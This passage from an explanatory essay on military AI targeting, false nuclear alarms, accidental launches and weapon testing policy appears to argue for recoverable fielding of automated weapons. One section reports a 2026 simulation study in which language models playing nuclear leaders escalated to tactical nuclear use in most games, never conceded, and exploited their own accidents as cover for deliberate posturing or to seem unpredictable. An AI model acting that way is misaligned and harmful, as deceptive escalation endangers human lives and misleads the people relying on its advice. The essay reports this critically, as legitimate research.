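Investigators with access to the records could separate these causes by restoring that morning's data, correcting the label, and rerunning the same version of the software, several times if its answers vary. If the school dropped off the list, it would not have been listed without the wrong label. If it stayed on, something in the model or its instructions was wrong too. Investigators would also need to know what the approving officer saw and how long the officer had to review it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, so ten people working around the clock could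 give each target about 14 minutes. Investigators can do all this only if the force has kept the inputs, the software version and a record of what was on the screen.

The military noticed this failure. Some Pentagon officials knew within hours that the United States was responsible, as the Chinese summary also reports. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The new checks could help if they cover systems like the one that held the 2019 note. But outsiders cannot judge the fix, because the inquiry was still unpublished in late October. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November elections. An official told CNN that the inquiry was delayed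 because it had to examine failures going back years.

These database problems predate Maven. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of flawed intelligence, killing three people. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin. The cause was known and likely to recur, and 27 years later an outdated database entry contributed to a much deadlier strike.

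### Who investigates now?

After the Kabul strike and years of reporting on deaths in Iraq and Syria, the Pentagon adopted a plan in August 2022 to prevent and investigate civilian harm. It hired specialists for its regional commands, set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and began building a database of incidents. The Army also reopened a school for "red teams", whose members challenge a plan before anyone carries it out, much as Said had recommended.

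Defense One reports that by the start of the Iran war, the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time, and Central Command had one specialist left out of 16. Hegseth had asked senior commanders in early 2025 how far to cut the programme. Nine preferred the largest option he offered, which kept about a third of the staff, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned him that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

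The DoD Inspector General (2026) found in May that the Army had stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors, and that the steering committee had not met since December 2024. The database, due to go into use in October 2025, would have given every command a standard way to report incidents. Without it, an investigator cannot easily see that two strikes in different countries had the same cause. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

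The programme had problems before the cuts. The inspector general found slow hiring, vague instructions and unreliable records of progress, and the programme fully met none of its 11 objectives by the deadline. The Army's acting secretary called it redundant. It is unclear whether a full staff would have saved the school, since the false label was years old when Hegseth took office and the earlier specialists had not caught it. Still, finding such errors was part of the specialists' job, and one person could not have reviewed a thousand targets in a day.

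Federal law still requires a policy on civilian casualties and a working protection centre. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply". Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader that it was already breaking the law. The Joint Staff maintained that the department was still meeting its legal duties.

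A partial reversal may be coming. In April the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported him. But in September the United States did not attend when a multinational group it had co-founded on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

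### Can deaths be the price of learning?

Many people would object to discussing q and expected failures at all. Researchers who test a risky drug need the consent of the people who take it, however many lives the drug may later save. An armed force that fields a flawed targeting system and plans to improve it from its mistakes has no such consent from the people it may kill, so on this view it treats their deaths as test results.

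Defenders of early fielding can answer that all weapons make some errors, including the ones that new systems replace. By the Pentagon's own figures, human analysts misidentified about one object in six. A force that accepted no errors could not fight, and then other people might die, as the coalition's spokesman argued about Raqqa. They can add that these deaths differ from an experiment on unwilling subjects, because the force does not need anyone to die in order to succeed and would much prefer that the system made no mistakes.

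This answer is enough to rebut the case for an absolute ban on weapons that sometimes err, but it depends on knowing the error rate. A commander who believes that one strike in 157 kills civilians may reasonably approve an attack that would be indefensible if the figure were one in five. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore has a strong reason to fund the investigators and databases that produce the figure, but the Pentagon has cut both.

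The argument also covers only the errors that remain after reasonable care. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed the school's bright walls and football pitch, so the outdated label could have been discovered before the strike.

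If nobody records a death, nobody learns from it, so the death cannot be justified by what was learned. Even when engineers learn something, the family may be owed an acknowledgement and compensation. The United States has for decades paid for such harm in some cases. Lawfare describes that practice as now in retreat, though Colby's proposal would keep staff to handle the payments.

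## Can an escalation be taken back once it has begun?

A force that strikes a family's house by mistake still decides what to do next. If it strikes another armed state by mistake, that state decides how to respond, and it usually knows much less about what went wrong.

Suppose an air-defence battery near a border mislabels a neighbour's patrol aircraft as an incoming missile and shoots it down. The neighbour's commanders know only that a missile hit their aircraft. They cannot inspect the battery's software, and they may lose more aircraft if they wrongly assume the shot was a mistake. They decide it was deliberate and bomb the battery. The bombing kills soldiers, and the first state's government now has to decide how to respond to a deliberate attack. Its engineers may find the software fault an hour later, but by then the two states are fighting over the bombing.

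A software fix stops the battery from mislabelling the next aircraft, but it cannot change how the neighbour interpreted the last shot. An honest explanation can still help if the neighbour receives and believes it before the bombers arrive.

Some invented numbers show how much the later steps matter. Suppose the fault causes one such error a year. The other side takes one error in 20 for an attack, strikes back in one of five such cases, and one in ten of those replies leads to war:

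1 × 1/20 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 1/1,000 per year

A fix that removes 80% of the errors lowers this to 1 in 5,000, so it is well worth having. But in a crisis, the other side might mistake half of all errors for attacks and respond to half of those. Each error would then have a 1 in 40 chance of starting a war.

### The flash crash

Stock markets have had a similar chain reaction and largely recovered from it. On 6 May 2010, major American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% in minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. According to TraderPlanet, regulators concluded that one large investor's computerised sell order had set off selling across the market. Other trading programs reacted to the falling prices and to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

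The Chicago exchange's computers briefly paused trading in the main futures contract. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger, but many firms had trading pauses of their own, according to Benzinga's *SEC report lessons learned from the flash crash*. After the close, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades, all at prices more than 60% away from those at 2.40 that afternoon. Staff at the two federal market regulators published a first account 12 days later, the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

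The remedy was only partial, since anyone who had sold at a 30% loss had to bear that loss. But it was possible because both sides of every trade had accepted the same exchange rules, and because most of the harm was lost money, which could be transferred back.

Nobody can pause two armed forces' weapons for a few seconds or cancel a missile hit afterwards, as a stock exchange can pause trading and cancel trades. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it needs time to meet, and any of its five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, can veto the demand. Rivals can at least agree in advance on how to explain an accident, though either government could still disbelieve the other's explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a protocol on emergency nuclear messages in 1976, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*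 (2022).

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The North American air-defence command, NORAD, watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine and radars then track the missile, so a real attack should normally show up on both. Ambiguous signals are routine. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences in 18 months at which duty officers evaluated a possible threat to North America. Only four incidents in that time led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officers, and none led to a conference that included the president.

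One of the four came on 9 November 1979, when data simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning computers. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) repeats a story from Robert Gates, later the CIA's director. In his account, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The archive dates these calls to November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

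The alarm ended because staff checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that some officers had doubted the warning from the start because tension with Moscow was low. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how the data had got into the live system. Engineers therefore addressed a broader cause, the testing of software on live computers. They built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

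The June 1980 alarms came from a different fault. NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. At Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, the screen showed two missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes, duty officers at all the command posts judged the data false because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

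Engineers then changed the software to catch any repeat. Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and reproduced it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, reports that the new software failed to stop the false message. Engineers often have to reproduce a failure to diagnose it, but here they did so on a line that reached nuclear bomber crews, who started their engines again.

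Later corrections were better. NORAD gave its test messages a different format and installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, which it previously could not see. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' under most conditions before alerting the bombers. This changed how people interpreted a warning, so it could also help with undiscovered faults, but it used up some of the few minutes bombers would have to escape a real attack. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead somebody to ignore a true one.

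Accounts differ on how dangerous these incidents were. Hart and Goldwater argued that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before any attack. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". He added that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the 1979 and 1980 failures but that false events had continued.

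The senators were probably right about the American side, since starting an engine is still far short of dropping a bomb. But the Soviet side could react too. According to the National Security Archive, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and respond, setting off a chain reaction. A Pentagon official would not rule it out, and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. No correction at NORAD could improve those safeguards. Even in peacetime, it was hard for the two governments to discuss the problem. When the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", Washington replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable.

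The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false, partly on a gut feeling, as Gizmodo recounts. He did not control any missiles, but his superiors depended on his report. According to the usual account, satellites had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust, and Soviet engineers later added a cross-check with a satellite in a different orbit. Unlike the Americans in 1979, Petrov could not take comfort from good relations between the two countries, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

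### Why do organisations learn so little from near misses?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan treats the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as "normal accidents", failures that people should expect in any very complex system. According to the National Security Archive, he argues that defence officials were reluctant to admit organisational failings and preferred to blame a cheap chip or a person who had loaded the wrong tape. Such causes are easy to remove and embarrass few people. The larger question is why the designers let the failure of one chip trigger a warning of nuclear attack.

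A good outcome also reassures people more than it should. Officials could conclude from June 1980 that human judgement works, but Sagan argues that the same fault might have turned out worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles then or a political crisis had made the officers more nervous.

NORAD learned more than this criticism might suggest, since it also changed its messages, displays and testing. But it made poor progress on the less embarrassing, more expensive problems. By 1980 the Air Force knew that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts processed data differently, so they could produce different assessments of the same event. Bowsher reported that about half of these differences remained in 1985. The Pentagon had promised to replace the computers by 1987, but by then it expected the new ones in 1992 at the earliest.

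*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) explains the debate between normal accident theorists and researchers on high-reliability organisations over whether accidents are inevitable in complex systems. Near misses do not settle the question, because people can read them either as luck or as proof of sound defences. The June 1980 alarms fit the second reading fairly well, because officers had several separate reasons to reject the data. Petrov's case looks more like luck. Sagan gave the organisations some credit, concluding in a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (Milan, 2016) that they had performed worse than people knew but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

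### India's accidental launch

All these alarms ended before anybody fired. But on 9 March 2022, an unarmed Indian cruise missile, a BrahMos, crossed into Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons. It flew for about seven minutes and came down roughly 125 kilometres inside Pakistan, according to The Quint's *BrahMos 'Misfire'*. It damaged a wall in a residential area but hurt nobody. Pakistan protested but did not fire back.

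So the claim that escalation gives no second try is wrong if it means that every serious error leads to war. India had time to investigate, and its account of the cause changed. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) says that the defence ministry first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. By August an inquiry had found that officers had not followed procedure, and the air force dismissed three of them, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). The air force later told a court in Delhi that the missile's combat connectors were still attached when a convoy set out, as The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* reports. Sagan's criticism applies here too, because dismissing three officers does not fix a launcher that can fire a missile when somebody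 forgets to disconnect it.

Correction had little to do with why the accidental launch did not escalate. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, points out that the missile carried no nuclear warhead, hit no military target, killed no one, and arrived during a time of relative calm. A Pakistani official described it as a nuclear-capable model, and a radar operator could not have seen that it was unarmed. India took 48 hours to confirm the accident, and until then Pakistan had to act without an official explanation. The two countries had agreed in 2005 to warn each other of missile tests, but that agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, not accidental launches of cruise missiles. If the same missile had hit an air base while the two armies were shelling each other in Kashmir, Pakistan would have had much more reason to treat it as an attack.

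The incidents that people can study are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that ended well. Four threat assessment conferences at NORAD all ended safely, but that would happen one time in 16 even if each had carried a 50% chance of disaster, so the record is weak evidence that the risk was low. It would be even weaker evidence if a disaster would have left nobody to write the senators' report, because anyone able to study the record would then find it clean whether the risk had been large or small. This bias is smaller for India and Pakistan, because other countries would have recorded a war between them.

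The lessons people draw are biased as well. In the known cases somebody waited, and it is tempting to conclude that somebody always will.

### Language models in simulated crises

In a simulation, researchers can count the crises that end in disaster as well as those that don't. In early experiments with language models, Rivera and others found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. Lamparth and others found in the same year that models were more aggressive than human national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

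In a later, larger study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option, with 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

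At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none ever did, even when losing badly.

Payne's program also simulated accidents. With a small probability, it replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model. About 86% of the games had at least one accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. In one of the accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen several small nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into a full exchange. (Some of Payne's footnotes list both accidental wars as GPT-5.2's own choices, but the main text explains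 that they were accidents.)

The models also used their own accidents. In one game, Claude reasoned that its opponent would not know Claude's escalation had been accidental, which gave it cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. GPT-5.2 saw its own accident as a chance to look dangerously unpredictable. Because even the side that knew about the error used it, the original mistake soon mattered less than how both players responded to it.

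There are good reasons to doubt that real crises would go this way. Payne acknowledges that the states were fictional and the victory conditions artificial. No people played the same games for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. The instructions also encouraged boldness. One leader's profile was risk-tolerant, and one scenario warned that the opportunity might not come again. Losing a nuclear war in a game has no consequences for a model, whereas fear strongly influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The study included only 21 games, and developers have since released newer models. Payne adds that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, although defence ministries are exploring their use as advisers.

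The 95% is therefore a poor estimate of anything outside the game. The GPT-5.2 result is more useful. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Still, testers who had tried only games without deadlines would have thought the model cautious.

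People have refrained from using nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but Payne suggests that this record may reflect survivorship bias, because there may not yet have been a crisis severe enough to break that restraint.

### How does a small yearly chance add up?

The accidents in Payne's games show how quickly small chances accumulate. A game of average length had about 31 moves, counting both sides. An accident rate of 6% per move would be enough to give about 85% of such games at least one:

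1 − 0.94³¹ ≈ 0.85

If the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, the chance of at least one in n years is likewise 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The invented border dispute, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of war each year, has about a 10% chance of war in a century. At 1% a year, that rises to about 63%. Given enough time, any fixed yearly chance above zero makes catastrophe almost certain.

Scouras, in *Reflections*, the final chapter of a study of nuclear risk, objects that this argument assumes the yearly chance never declines. The world changes too fast, in his view, for anybody to trust a projection more than about a decade ahead. The objection makes a large difference:

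| Yearly chance | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1%, constant | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% at first, falling by a twentieth each year | 8% | 17% | 18% |
| 1% at first, rising by a fiftieth each year | 10% | 57% | 96% |

If the risk keeps falling by a twentieth a year, the total never goes much above 18%, so a risk above zero does not by itself make catastrophe inevitable. But the objection works in both directions, as the last row shows, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Scouras writes that experts are highly uncertain and that the probability could be high or low.

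Correcting faults after false alarms can lower the yearly chance. NORAD's new message format probably did, though nobody can measure by how much. New weapons, faster warning systems and worse relations between the states that own them can raise it again. Even in the case where the yearly chance falls, more than two-fifths of the century's risk comes in the first ten years, before most of the improvement.

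## How can an irreversible failure be made recoverable?

If much of the risk comes early, a force cannot rely only on later fixes. Designers and commanders have some control over what kind of failure a flaw will cause. Suppose an air-defence computer mistakes a friendly jet for a missile. The aircrew may die if the computer controls a launcher, but if it only records its label in a file, an engineer can find the error the next morning and could learn much the same thing from it as from a shootdown.

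No one can reverse a death, but a force can arrange to find a flaw while little depends on the system, and it can limit the damage from the first failure.

### Finding flaws early

The most direct way is to run the new system in the field without authority to fire. It receives live radar data and records what it would have done, while crews keep using the old system. Its failures are then survivable, and staff can detect them by later checking each label against the aircraft's true identity. For example, the flaw described earlier causes one failure every ten days on average across a fleet. If every battery runs the software silently and staff check every track, they have about a 95% chance of seeing the flaw within 30 days.

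The main weakness is that staff cannot always identify an aircraft afterwards. They can confirm friendly aircraft from landing records, but if an unidentified drone flies away, they may never learn what it was. Commanders may also cut silent operation short because it delays use of the new weapon.

Staged fielding gives the working weapon to a few units first. This can reveal flaws that appear only when the weapon really fires, and it makes failures more survivable because fewer people are at risk. But flaws also take proportionally longer to appear. If 5% of the fleet receives the software, the same flaw causes one failure every 200 days, so a 60-day trial has about a 74% chance of finding nothing. Commanders could easily take that result as permission to equip everyone. The first units may also be unusually well trained or posted somewhere quiet.

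Near-miss reporting reveals failures even when a crew has prevented the harm. In American civil aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and controllers, who receive some protection from penalties in return. A military crew that overruled a wrong label has equally useful information, but may not report it if doing so feels like admitting fault. Reports also achieve nothing if they stop before reaching people who can fix the problem, as the complaints about the Gettysburg's IFF did.

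Independent recording makes a failure easier to observe and reproduce. Someone other than the unit and the manufacturer should hold the records of inputs and decisions, since both may have reasons to prefer one explanation. But even a perfect recording contains only what the system received, so at Minab it might not have revealed that the database was wrong.

### Limiting the damage

Limits on area, duration and number of shots make a failure easier to survive. A limit on shots is the most dependable, because a counter works even when the computer has misidentified everything. If each of 20 batteries can fire only twice before a person has to authorise more shots, a flaw they all share can cause at most 40 wrong shots before that check.

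Area limits depend on good navigation, which an enemy can jam, and on knowing who else is in the area. They are also harder to apply when the target moves. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that aircraft had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

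An abort function lets an operator stop a weapon already on its way, and a self-destruct device can destroy one that has lost its target. Both make a failure more survivable, but they have limits. An abort works only if somebody recognises the mistake in time, and an interceptor may reach its target within seconds. Self-destruction can drop debris on people below. It also destroys evidence that engineers need, unless the weapon has already transmitted its data.

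Recovery also depends on who may stop the weapon. Under the White House memorandum of June 2026, agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from a supplier switching off a system during a battle. But it also means that a manufacturer who discovers a dangerous fault needs the government's approval before disabling the system.

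Human approval gives a person the chance to stop a shot at a wrongly labeled target. It fails if that person has no independent information, or has learned to trust the screen, as Patriot crews had. It can also hide a flaw in the software. If an operator rejects ten bad recommendations a day without recording them, nobody gets hurt and the software appears to work well. Officials who later remove the operator will be overestimating the software.

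Different units can also run different software, so that one flaw does not affect them all. In the earlier example, 300 weapons shared a flaw whose trigger occurred on one night in 3,000. If the force instead installs three separately written programs, each on 100 weapons and each with its own equally rare flaw, the expected number of weapon failures over 1,000 days is still 100. The chance of at least one trigger rises from 28% to 63%, but each trigger affects only 100 weapons. Smaller, more frequent failures are easier to survive and learn from.

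Separately written programs often have similar flaws. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. A force that uses three programs also has to test and repair all three.

### Why remove a hazard instead of warning about it?

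The Pentagon's standard method for choosing among safeguards is MIL-STD-882. The current edition is still the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, lists an amendment dated 27 September 2023, and a safety supplement issued in May by the Department of the Air Force (2026) cites edition E. In 2024 a working group identified 62 gaps in the standard and planned for a possible edition F, according to slides from NDIA, a defence industry association. The Pentagon does not appear to have issued edition F.

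According to AcqNotes, a reference site on Pentagon acquisition, safety staff rate each hazard's severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and its probability, from improbable to frequent. A chart combines the two ratings into a level of risk. A catastrophic hazard is a high risk if staff expect it to occur at least occasionally, a serious risk if its probability is remote, and a medium risk if it is improbable. The higher the risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it.

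This ranking is a poor guide to whether a force can recover. Its highest category, catastrophic, begins at a single death, so it includes both a fratricide and an unintended nuclear launch. The ranking also leaves out the chance that anyone would notice the failure, which some civilian manufacturers score separately. Because probabilities are hard to estimate for software, the standard also ranks software by how much control it has over something dangerous, and requires more analysis and testing as that control grows.

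Once staff have ranked a hazard, they should remove it if they can. AcqNotes gives the order of preference, from most to least effective. The cases already described supply an example of each step:

| Preference | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a design without the hazard | NORAD stopped sending test messages in the format of an attack warning |
| 2 | Alter the design to make harm rarer or less severe | Narrower criteria, so that a descending Tornado does not look like a missile |
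| 3 | Add a safety device | A lock that prevents a BrahMos from firing while its launcher is on the road |
| 4 | Add a warning | A cockpit light that shows when IFF has failed |
| 5 | Rely on procedures and training | Teaching Patriot crews to question the label on the screen |

Warnings rank low because somebody has to notice them, believe them and have time to act. A lock, such as one that blocks a target when the intelligence on it is old, doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

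Much of the danger of a weapon such as a missile is essential to its purpose, so designers cannot remove all of it. Removing a hazard usually means giving up one use of the weapon, such as automatic fire in airspace shared with friendly aircraft, and commanders may find that they needed that use.

### What must officials check before fielding, and after a change?

The main American rule on these safeguards is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). That version still applies because the update Trump ordered is apparently overdue. He also ordered annual reviews, which give the directive its first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

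All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons need realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off. For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must also give approval before formal development and again before fielding.

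Before approving a weapon at the second review, Pentagon officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it after fielding quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. They must also confirm that monitoring will detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. Both requirements are sensible, but neither limits how many failures happen before the correction.

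After a later change to the weapon, testers have to check that critical safety features still work. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive gives no threshold, so officials have to judge whether a retrained neural network counts as a substantially different algorithm.

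The Department of Defense exempts many air-defence weapons from the senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they target objects and not people. It exists because a person may have no time to approve each shot. Yet Patriot and Aegis, which have destroyed friendly jets and an airliner, do this kind of work. Exempt systems still need testing and a legal review.

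For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the testing rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent. Later that year, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a provision on these waivers among the notable parts of the 2026 defence act.

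The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further human input. Officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. One told reporters that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*.

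The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, probably including targeting software such as Maven. CSIS, a Washington think tank, would close this gap by treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, also requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty, but the directive requires a preliminary legal review before development, a full one before fielding, and one for any modification.

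Legal reviews are narrower than safety reviews. A classifier that mistakes one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile might be lawful, because the laws of war do not prohibit a force from killing its own pilots by mistake. Lawyers are more likely to object to errors that endanger civilians, but they need test results that show how often such errors happen. Article 36 does not prescribe any tests or specify how large a software change must be to require a new review.

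### Who does the independent testing?

Several of these checks depend on the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges weapons independently of the services that buy them. Under the directive, the office sets the standards for collecting data on fielded weapons and directs the testing of later changes. Military Times (2025) reported that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff when Hegseth ordered it in May 2025 to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed deploying weapons, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

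The cuts reduced the testing office's ability to oversee testing, according to a GAO finding quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). GAO found that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the remaining staff each have more programmes, sometimes in kinds of warfare they know little about. As a result, troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", and crews would not know to take the precautions they could take against a known fault.

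In February 2026 the office was already overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track route for new weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff told GAO (2026) that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

Hegseth is right that testing can be faster, but it still takes testers. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), which made 13 recommendations to the Pentagon, found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them earlier and more often during development.

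### From silent operation to automatic fire

Suppose an army has a new classifier that distinguishes hostile drones and missiles from friendly aircraft. The army plans to run it silently at first, then let it make recommendations, and finally let it fire automatically within limits. The army decides in advance what evidence each step requires, so that nobody can lower the standard after a quiet month.

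During silent operation, the army asks for 30,000 friendly tracks with none labelled hostile. By the rule of three, this would put the error rate below about 1 in 10,000. But the same transport aircraft flying the same route every day provides much less evidence than varied flights, so the army also asks for tracks in bad weather, from damaged aircraft and from aircraft with dead transponders. It can stage some of these on a range with empty launchers.

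The 2003 invasion of Iraq, with its 41,000 coalition flights and two Patriot shootdowns, gives an idea of what an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean:

| Use of the classifier | Expected wrong shots in 41,000 flights |
|---|---|
| Silent operation | 0 |
| Recommendation, if crews reject nine wrong labels in ten | 0.4 |
| Recommendation, if crews accept every label | 4 |
| Automatic fire everywhere | 4 |
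| Automatic fire only where one friendly flight in 100 goes | 0.04 |

The table assumes that every wrong label leads to a shot unless a crew or a limit prevents it. On that assumption, a system could label 30,000 tracks without error and still be twice as dangerous to friendly aircraft as Patriot was. That risk may be acceptable if the system just makes recommendations, but only if crews reject most of its mistakes.

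The army can measure how often crews catch wrong labels before it starts the second stage. In exercises, instructors can insert 200 wrong labels and count how many the crews accept. If crews accept 20, they have caught 90% of them. The rate in live use may be lower, because a jet with a dead transponder can confuse the crew as well as the software, and because crews look harder when they expect a test. During live use, operators should therefore record their own judgement on some tracks before they see the label. They should also record every recommendation they reject, so that engineers learn about errors that hurt nobody.

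Before allowing automatic fire, the army needs evidence about shots as well as tracks. If all 40 shots the classifier has recommended in combat were correct, its true error rate could still be as high as 7.5%. The army also fires live missiles at target drones while other aircraft fly nearby, and measures how long an order to stop takes to work when the radio link is jammed.

The system then starts with one battery, in airspace closed to friendly aircraft, and only against small, low-flying drones. The battery may fire two shots in any 20 minutes before a person has to authorise more. An officer can switch it off at any time. If it fires at a friendly or civilian aircraft, the system goes back to only recommending shots until investigators find the cause.

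A new version of the model should go back to running silently beside the old one. A fleet that tracks 1,000 friendly aircraft a day could collect the 30,000 tracks within Hegseth's 30 days. This is probably the best way to reconcile his deadline with serious testing, although the tracks will cover only the conditions the fleet meets that month.

Some failures cannot appear while the system runs silently, classifying targets without firing. A missile has its own seeker, which can pick the wrong target, as it did when White was killed. Firing also puts interceptors and debris in the sky, which the radar has to distinguish from the next attackers. Crews, too, behave differently when the label on the screen can lead to a death.

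The enemy has no reason to respond to a system that never fires, but once the system starts firing, the enemy will look for its limits. It might send two cheap decoys to use up the two automatic shots, then an armed drone while the battery waits for a person to authorise a third shot. The army could raise the limit to four, but a flaw could then cause twice as many wrong shots before anyone steps in.

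## When is it safer to field a flawed weapon early?

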